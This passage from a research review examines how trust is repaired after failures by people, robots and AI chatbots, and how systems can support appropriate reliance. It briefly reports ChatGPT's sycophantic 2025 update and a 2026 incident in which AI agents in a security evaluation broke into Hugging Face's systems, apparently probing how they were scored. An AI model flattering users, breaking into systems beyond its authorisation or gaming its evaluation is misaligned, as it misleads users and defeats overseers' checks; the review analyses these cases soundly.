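| Apology, no earlier deception | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Deception made no difference in round three, because most players had already stopped trusting their partner after two rounds without a return. As the $9 payments continued in later rounds, players whose partner had only been selfish began to trust again, but many whose partner had also lied did not. A promise sped up recovery when the partner hadn't lied, though good behaviour alone eventually restored as much trust. After two broken promises, a third had almost no effect at first.

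Four rounds of good behaviour are too few to support Schweitzer and colleagues' claim that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". The long-run estimate comes from extending a fitted curve, and its standard error is 0.17. The gap in round six is much better supported, but part of it may be due to lost money rather than lying. The false messages made players more likely to pass in round two, so more of the deceived players lost their $6.

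The apology that failed expressed regret but included no commitment, whereas the accountant's apology included a promise that the offence would not happen again. Some of the benefit that Kim and colleagues attribute to apologising may therefore come from the promise.

### Accepting the blame or sharing it

Someone who admits a failure can still choose how much blame to accept. Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame is Better than Less*, showed 189 students the accountant's interview again, but this time she always apologised and either took the blame herself or attributed the offence to outside causes. Taking the blame repaired trust better when she had lacked knowledge, while pointing to outside causes worked better when she had acted deliberately.

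The second result is odd, because people are least likely to believe an excuse for a deliberate act. Kim and colleagues suggest that a reputation for dishonesty is so damaging that even a doubtful excuse is worth having. In WashU's *Asking forgiveness is not always as easy as saying ‘I’m sorry’*, Kurt Dirks adds that people expect someone who has acted immorally once to do it again. An excuse gives them some reason to think the act was an exception.

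Saying nothing is a poor response to both integrity and competence failures. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, tested silence in two experiments with participants from two countries. After an integrity failure, silence, like an apology, does nothing to dispel the suspicion of guilt. After a competence failure, it gives no sign that things will improve, which is also the problem with a denial.

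*When Robots Say No* describes a similar result with robots. In a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen, explanations that blamed external factors repaired trust best, and those that cited integrity problems repaired it worst. Blaming external factors helps a user predict the next failure only if the explanation is true.

The medium of an apology may also matter. In three experiments, Gao and Yan (*Verbal or Written?*, 2022) found that written apologies repaired trust better after integrity failures, and spoken ones after competence failures. They reason that a written apology is a lasting commitment. That reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot, which puts almost everything in writing.

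### Do people judge machines the same way?

People react differently when a machine seems to break a moral rule. Alarcon, Gibson and Jessup (2020) paired participants with a robot that violated their trust and later tried to regain it (*Trust Repair in Performance, Process, and Purpose Factors of Human-Robot Trust*). The violation damaged views of the robot's process and purpose more than its performance, and only the performance ratings recovered. This fits the theory, since process and purpose are the nearest machine equivalents of integrity and good intentions.

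The broadest test of repairs is *A robot should compensate for its mistakes*, which tested five responses to each of two kinds of failure. Online participants worked on a shared task with a robot that repeatedly failed, either by performing badly or by acting immorally. After each failure the robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained, offered compensation or stayed silent. Moral failures reduced moral trust (roughly, belief that the robot is honest and principled) and willingness to work with the robot again more than poor performance did.

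The main finding was that compensation worked best overall. If the accountant experiments applied directly, denial should have worked best after the moral failures. Denial also does badly in other robot studies. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, integrity failures reduced moral trust more than competence failures did, and competence failures reduced trust in performance more, as with people. But after both kinds of failure, a robot's denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites experiments in which denial was sometimes worse than no repair at all.

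A likely reason is that a denial works only when people have some doubt about what happened, and participants in robot experiments usually see the offence. A robot that denies it is in the same position as the accountant after a guilty verdict. If this is right, the difference comes from the evidence and has little to do with whether the accused is a machine. No experiment has tested this by giving people the same unproven accusation against a robot and against a person.

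*Trust violations due to error or choice* notes that some robot studies found denial better for repairing trust after integrity failures and apology better after failures of ability, while others found the opposite.

Compensation has an advantage over words because it costs money. A company that promises in advance to pay users $10 for every wrong answer would pay an average of 20 cents per answer if its system is wrong 2% of the time, and $3 if it is wrong 30% of the time. A company that knows its system is bad would therefore be foolish to make the offer. Payment after a failure is weaker evidence, since a dishonest company may also refund its victims once it is caught. Compensation could also raise trust in a robot that keeps misbehaving, as the robot in this experiment did.

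### The system, the maker or both

Integrity normally implies intentions, and it isn't obvious that a robot has any. *Trust violations due to error or choice* tried to create a moral failure that didn't require the machine to be greedy or deceitful. In a simulated military mission, a human or robotic partner led the way and warned of danger. When the participant ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk.

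Explaining a choice repaired only perceived ability, even when the partner was a robot, so participants were willing to rate a robot lower for its priorities. The researchers argue that those priorities are the developers'. In their example, people who feel that a security robot patrolling a car park invades their privacy may come to distrust the robot, the company that built it and the one that deployed it.

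Ratings of a robot's integrity can't show which of these parties people are judging. A participant who has to rate the robot will give it a number even if she blames its makers. The same paper also reviews work suggesting that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, the robot's low integrity score may partly reflect the fact that it led someone into danger.

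Whether users blame the assistant or its owner matters for repairing trust. With the shopping assistant that earns its owner more commission on poor products, a user who blames the assistant should be satisfied when a new version replaces it, but one who blames the owner should expect the new version to do the same thing and would want to know whether the commission scheme had changed. An experimenter could test this by telling some people that the company had replaced the model and others that it had replaced its policy, then comparing how much trust each group regained.

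Advice for companies may not match advice for individuals. Fuoli et al. point out that crisis communication specialists have generally considered apology the best way to restore a company's image, whereas experiments on individuals find that denial can work better after an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing. An AI failure involves both cases, because the chatbot talks like an individual and a company is responsible for it.

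### When the distrusted party explains itself

Two recent failures at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show how hard it can be to classify what went wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also disclosed that some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because other tests looked good.

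Flattery looks like insincerity, but the account attributes it to a training mistake, which is a competence failure. The detail about the testers complicates this because it makes part of the mistake a choice, and in the military simulation, explaining a choice restored less trust. But the same detail also makes the account more believable, since a company that wanted only to excuse itself would have had good reason to leave it out.

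In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, each published a technical report in August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal its answers.

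The incident involved two failures. Whatever their goal, the agents disregarded accepted rules, which is an integrity failure if that concept applies to software at all. OpenAI failed to contain them, which looks like a competence failure. OpenAI benefits if readers accept the milder interpretation of its agents' behaviour, so a sceptic would discount that interpretation if it came only from the company. An outside investigator has less to gain from it. None of these reports measured public trust, so they can't show whether a frank account or an independent one restores any of it.

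The accountancy board's ruling is the closest experimental evidence on outside investigation. Averaged over both charges and both replies, the candidate's integrity rating was 1.6 points higher when the board found her innocent than when it found her guilty. Ratings after an apology and after a denial differed by less than 0.1 on average, because each reply helped in some cases and hurt in others. The ruling also showed whether her reply had been truthful. In a pilot study, people rated her integrity at 5.11 before hearing of any deliberate offence and 2.14 just after. Her rating was 4.39 after a denial alone and 5.30 after the board confirmed the denial, which is close to the pilot's starting level. The comparison with the pilot is loose because the groups were different.

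An outside finding can also lower trust, and it should if the party is guilty. How much weight the finding deserves depends on the investigator. Participants had no reason to think that the accountancy board depended on the candidate for files or goodwill. An organisation that investigates an AI company, however, may need the company's permission to see its records. A distrustful user will want to know who chose those records, whether the investigators could publish without approval and who paid for the work.

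A developer accused of dishonesty often has to respond before anyone has investigated. The accountant's results are evidence against confessing to something that may not have happened. When she apologised for a deliberate offence and the board then cleared her, her integrity rating was still only 3.39, nearly two points below that of the candidate who had truthfully denied it. Denying too early is just as risky if the charge turns out to be true, and silence also does poorly. The obvious alternative is to say what is and isn't known and give outsiders the records, but the accountant experiments didn't test that reply.

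## How can a system restore appropriate reliance and not merely raise trust?

Suppose a user disagrees with an assistant on 100 two-option questions, and the assistant is right on 80 of them. It has just made an embarrassing mistake, so she follows only half of its advice, roughly at random. She accepts 40 right answers and rejects 10 wrong ones, so she makes 50 correct decisions.

An assistant that has lost a user's trust might give her 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. An apology could win back some of her trust, so that she follows 75% of the advice whether it is right or wrong, which means 60 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. If the assistant instead shows a cue that separates its strong answers from its weak ones, she still follows 60 of the right answers but only 4 of the wrong ones.

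| | Advice followed | Right answers followed | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the failure | 50 | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50 |
| With an apology | 75 | 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 65 |
| With a cue | 64 | 60 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 |

A company that measured success by how much advice people followed would choose the apology, although the cue leads to 11 more correct decisions.

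The apology helped only because the assistant was usually right. If the assistant had been right on 40 of the 100 questions, the same apology would have reduced her correct decisions from 50 to 45, while a cue that worked equally well would have raised them to 78.

In the original example, however, she would do best by following every answer, which gives 80 correct decisions. Of the 36 answers she rejected as weak, 20 were right, so even on those the assistant was right more often than she was. Using a cue to decide which answers to reject works better than following every answer only if the user is more likely than the system to be right on the rejected ones.

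Researchers define appropriate reliance differently, and the definition affects how a study rates users who follow all of a system's advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts any correct decision as appropriate reliance, so a user who always follows a system that is right 80% of the time scores 80%. Raees and Papangelis use a definition that requires users to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, which this user doesn't do. Studies should report both measures, because users who accept all advice can look skilful when the system is accurate.

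### Showing how sure the system is

The most obvious cue is the system's own confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested confidence displays on 5,151 people. Each person read one exchange in which a chatbot answered a question about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with a high or low confidence label, a confidence percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or nothing. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether it had been right, and rated it again.

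People thought high-confidence answers were slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 against 3.62 on a five-point scale). Once they learned whether the answers were right, the type of display no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Among people who saw a confidence display, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 after low-confidence ones.

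The experiment can't show whether an accurate confidence display helps. High and low confidence each appeared with both right and wrong answers, so the display was not calibrated, and participants couldn't learn how reliable it was from a single exchange.

In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work, so she wouldn't need to. Even a perfectly calibrated display could lead her to check too little.

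Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should err towards low confidence, because people see following bad advice as worse than missing good advice. But caution has a drawback if it applies to every answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, without making them more accurate. In the example of 100 disagreements, hedging that lowered the share of advice followed from 75% to 50% would mean 15 fewer correct decisions.

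Even a well-calibrated display may not improve decisions. The same paper describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted more of the AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones, as they should. Their decisions were no better, because they did poorly on the same cases as the AI. The 36 weak answers have the same problem, since knowing that the assistant is unsure helps only users who know the right answer or can find it.

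Uncertainty displays can also discourage people from checking an AI's answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays at several levels of detail. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces, made people agree with the AI more but did not help them detect its errors. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer made them click fewer links and search the web less. They apparently treated the display as a substitute for checking, although it came from the same system as the answer.

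Showing alternatives may work better on hard questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's two leading answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI got right. On the 76 it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. The paper presents this as a test for over-reliance, but if people had simply deferred to the AI, their accuracy on its errors should have fallen.

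*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared probabilities with written explanations on abstract pattern puzzles. People who saw the probabilities agreed with 75.8% of the AI's right predictions and recovered from 37.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations, the figures were 84.2% and 16.2%. The explanations seem to have been more persuasive whether the AI was right or wrong, but neither difference was statistically significant. People solved only 24.6% of these puzzles without help, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

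### Accuracy by type of question

The student would learn little from being told that her chatbot is right 90% of the time. If she knew it was right on 98% of school biology questions but only 70% of number comparisons, she could doubt its comparison of 50 and 5000 and still believe what it says about DNA.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of information by asking 272 people to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as age, education and working hours. An AI system gave predictions that were right for 32 of the 40. One group also saw the system's accuracy on similar people, such as "82.5%". The researchers calculated this figure by training a second, simpler model to sort cases by how often the AI system got them wrong.

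| Participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups were more accurate than the AI's own 80%, so specific information seems to have helped them overrule it when it was wrong. But the gains were small. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, also seeing the AI's confidence raised accuracy by 3.5 points, about twice the standard error, and seeing its accuracy on similar people raised it by 2.5 points, about 1.4 times the standard error.

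The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that four came with a low figure and four with a high one. Compared with people who saw only predictions, those who saw either kind of figure were less likely to follow the errors with low figures and more likely to follow those with high figures. Such a display therefore shifts users' mistakes towards the cases where the display itself is wrong. The second model correctly predicted whether the first was right only 66% of the time, and a more accurate one should help more.

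Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, so they could judge how far to trust the figures. Without such feedback, users who distrust the source of a stated accuracy may doubt that figure too. The evidence on stated accuracy is mixed. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes one experiment in which a higher stated accuracy raised trust, though the size of the increase depended on the accuracy people then observed. It also describes another in which a higher stated accuracy had no significant effect on reliance.

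### Deciding before seeing the advice

A system can also change when it gives its advice. People who must commit to an answer first have to think about the question instead of simply accepting the advice. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this reduced over-reliance, compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. In another experiment, veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed less often with the AI.

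In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. Their participants predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, the same task as in the team's 2025 study of explanations. About half of the 298 participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and the others answered before seeing it.

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion raised the odds of agreeing with a wrong suggestion by about 58%. It raised the odds of agreeing with suggestions in general by only about 20%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, so the extra agreement seems to have been mainly with bad advice. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to another view.

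That interpretation is uncertain because the measure counts every wrong suggestion, including those that matched the participant's own first answer. People who saw the advice immediately had no recorded first answer, so the comparison could not be limited to cases where the participant initially disagreed with the AI. Some of the increase could have come from people who made the same mistake as the AI and felt confirmed in it, rather than from people who gave up a right answer because of the AI's advice. Participants also had nothing at stake and did not learn whether they were right until the end.

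Because the results conflict, it is doubtful that having users answer before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. It is also not obvious that this would reduce distrust. The student had already settled on four bases before the chatbot answered, so she had her own answer to defend.

In the same experiment, reported trust correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often people agreed with the AI. Trust was higher with explanations than without them when people had answered first (3.34 versus 3.20 on a five-point scale), but lower when they had not (3.09 versus 3.25). Studies that collect a first answer may therefore produce findings about explanations that don't apply to everyday chatbot use.

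### Telling people to be sceptical

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a stronger warning in four small experiments with 131 people in total. They told some participants to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice from a simulated AI, and gave the others neutral instructions. Participants sorted either abstract figures or real and fake images, first alone and then with the AI's advice. The advice started at 90% accuracy, fell in steps to 45%, and then improved again.

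They measured performance with *d′*, a statistic for how well someone separates two categories, where zero means guessing. The table shows how *d′* changed when participants had advice.

| Instruction | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +1.5 | −0.68 |
| Stay sceptical | +1.4 | −0.64 |

The instruction slightly reduced the benefit of good advice. It may also have reduced the harm from bad advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Only one of the four experiments showed the improvement that Peters and Scharlau expected.

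Scepticism failed here because, like an apology, it did not help people decide which answers to doubt. Timing may also matter. Peters and Scharlau mention one study in which a disclaimer before the conversation had no effect on attitudes, and another in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced over-reliance.

Giving users a specific reason to doubt an AI may work better than telling them to doubt it. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), people made predictions about business processes with help from an AI. Those who believed the AI had low accuracy performed better than those who believed it had high accuracy, and explanations improved their performance more. The researchers suggest that people with low expectations read the explanations more critically. This is evidence against the idea that doubtful users always discount explanations,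 though a low accuracy label is a much milder cause of doubt than watching a system fail.

### Repairing trust and dampening it

A general warning lowers trust even in people who already have too little. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) proposed matching the treatment to the person, with trust repair for people who trust a robot less than it deserves and trust dampening for people who trust it more than it deserves. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) expresses this by comparing the user's estimate of the robot's chance of success with the true chance. The robot should dampen trust if the estimate is too high and repair it if the estimate is too low.

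de Visser and colleagues also introduced "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that two partners build up over many interactions. They expect it to predict how well a long relationship will fare. If so, the same mistake should do less damage in an established team than in a new one. Goodwill can also mislead, however, because a person who likes her robot may excuse an error that she ought to treat as a warning.

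Dampening lowers reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones. It can still be worth doing when it reduces accuracy, if the errors it prevents are harmful enough. In the example of 100 disagreements, when the share of advice followed falls from 75% to 50%, the user accepts 5 fewer wrong answers but also rejects 20 more right ones. This is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as ignoring a right one, which might be true for a drug dose but probably isn't for a film recommendation.

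Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, also suggest reducing the amount of trust a task requires. They think teams should aim for trust that is good enough for the job. If a robot searching a building finds a civilian who needs help getting out, people may not trust it to choose between the search and the rescue. A human can make that decision, and the robot can go back to searching without anyone having to change their opinion of it. Similarly, a chatbot could find the relevant passages in a textbook and leave the conclusion to the student.

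### A chatbot that tracks trust

Matching the treatment to the person requires a running estimate of how much she trusts the system and how much she should. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a prototype chatbot that calculates both on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate of the user's trust comes mostly from whether she accepts each response, with a smaller weight on her ratings. The estimate of the system's trustworthiness combines evidence for and against it, such as corrections and detected flaws. The chatbot then subtracts one from the other:

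Gap = user's estimated trust − system's estimated trustworthiness

If the gap is above a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, CRiDiT classifies the user as over-trusting and prompts her to check the output. If the gap is below the negative of that threshold, it classifies her as under-trusting and shows a message that the system performs well in general and she can rely on it. CRiDiT can also change the instructions to the underlying language model so that the model corrects a flaw or explains its limits.

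Fifteen people used the prototype for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. They did not know that a human operator was judging the evidence, inserting some of the flaws and deciding when to intervene. The trial therefore shows how the design behaves but not whether it improves decisions.

When CRiDiT classified users as over-trusting and showed them only a warning, their estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. Corrections narrowed the gap between users' trust and the system's estimated trustworthiness in all six cases of over-trust, but partly because every correction automatically raised the trustworthiness estimate. Users' trust also rose in three of the six. Extra explanations narrowed the gap in only one of four cases, because they tended to raise the trust of users who already trusted the system too much.

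The starting values caused a bigger problem. Ding and colleagues set the system's initial trustworthiness to 0.925, the language model's score on a broad multiple-choice test called MMLU. Participants' initial trust averaged 0.658, so CRiDiT classified all fifteen as under-trusting before they had asked it anything, although nobody knew how good the model was at their particular task. The threshold was also so small that the gap between trust and trustworthiness exceeded it in 103 of the 144 steps.

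More careful settings would fix those faults, but a single gap between trust and trustworthiness has a deeper weakness. A user's overall trust can match the system's overall accuracy even when she follows incorrect advice and rejects correct advice. In the example of 100 disagreements, if trust is the share of advice the user follows and trustworthiness is the assistant's 80% accuracy, the gap after the apology is 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05, and CRiDiT would class her as well calibrated. With the cue, the gap is 0.64 − 0.80 = −0.16, so CRiDiT would class her as under-trusting and prompt her to rely on the system more. Yet she makes 76 correct decisions with the cue and 65 with the apology.

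Ding and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that a system should compare the evidence behind the two estimates as well as the estimates themselves. They also point out that the remedies in trust research mostly address underuse, while ways to reduce reliance have come largely from outside that research.

### Whether trust should be the aim

Restoring trust has a practical purpose in human–robot teams. Webb and Hunt argue that a mission can fail if people trust their robots too little to cooperate with them. Likewise, a chatbot can't help someone who has stopped using it.

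Peters and Scharlau argue that distrust is also useful. AI systems make mistakes, and distrust gives people a reason to look for them. People can still use a system they distrust while double-checking what matters. The results give this view some support. Participants who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice, though they also gained less from right advice. Trust fell during the run of errors and did not recover when the advice improved. Performance did recover, which suggests that people can benefit from good advice again without regaining their trust in the system.

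In her work on public institutions, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be more trustworthiness, not more trust. Applied to AI, this would mean that developers should make systems more accurate, give people the means to judge them, and let trust follow. One advantage of this goal is that a company can't meet it with a well-worded apology.

The weakness of this position is that people may not notice an improvement. Entomologists who saw a system's errors first still distrusted it after 19 right answers in a row. Untrustworthy AI can also deceive people into trusting it through the same effects that make explanations persuasive, as Spillner and colleagues note, citing Banovic and colleagues (2023). A developer that has made its system more reliable therefore has to show this in a way that a worse competitor can't copy, for example with records that outsiders can test.

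Systems that adapt to a user's trust make this dispute more pressing. Srinivasan and Thomason found that explanations helped most when they appeared at moments of low trust, but a system that can detect a user's doubt can also use it to time pressure on her. Webb and Hunt discuss estimating trust from people's eye movements and from how closely they move in step with a robot, signals that users might not realise anyone is measuring.

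A system can manipulate users even when its designers mean well. CRiDiT's designers wanted to correct both too much and too little trust, but their starting values made the system treat every new user's caution as an error. A company setting these values for its own product has a financial reason to set them high.

Two checks would help distinguish assistance from manipulation. The first is whether the system lowers trust as readily as it raises it. The second is whether an intervention makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since pressure alone would make them accept more of both. An outside auditor could test this by inserting known errors and comparing how often users accept them with the adaptive feature on and off.

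### What developers ask of their assistants

In their published guidelines for assistant behaviour, OpenAI (the Model Spec) and Anthropic (Claude's constitution) both ask the assistant to express uncertainty when it has reason to be uncertain, and warn it against telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic also wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes without excessive self-criticism. The Model Spec ranks possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

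The experiments support ranking confident wrong answers last, because they are especially damaging to trust. But the ranking doesn't settle when to hedge, since the assistant doesn't know whether its answer is right. Suppose a confident right answer scores 2 points, a hedged right answer 1, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −2. Hedging is then never the best choice. The assistant should answer confidently if it is more than 50% sure and otherwise say nothing. If a confident wrong answer scores −6 instead, the assistant should hedge whenever it is between 50% and 83% sure. Both sets of scores fit the ranking, so the right amount of hedging depends on how much harm a confident error would do.

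The guidelines' emphasis on matching confidence to knowledge is sound, because indiscriminate hedging makes people accept fewer answers without improving accuracy. However, users interpret the same statement of confidence differently, so an assistant would do better to say what it is unsure of and how to check it. "I'm less sure about the dose for children, which is on the leaflet" gives a user more to act on than "I'm 85% confident".

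The closest evidence on admitting mistakes is Sen and Lee's experiment, in which people rated a chatbot more highly when it corrected itself than when someone else corrected it. This supports having assistants admit their errors, at least when the errors would come out anyway. It is just as important that assistants not tell users what they want to hear, because an admission means little from an assistant that also retracts correct answers.

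Behaviour guidelines can't supply everything that helped in the experiments. An assistant can't reliably work out its own accuracy on genetics questions during a conversation. Its developer would have to measure that accuracy, publish it by type of question and update it with each new model.
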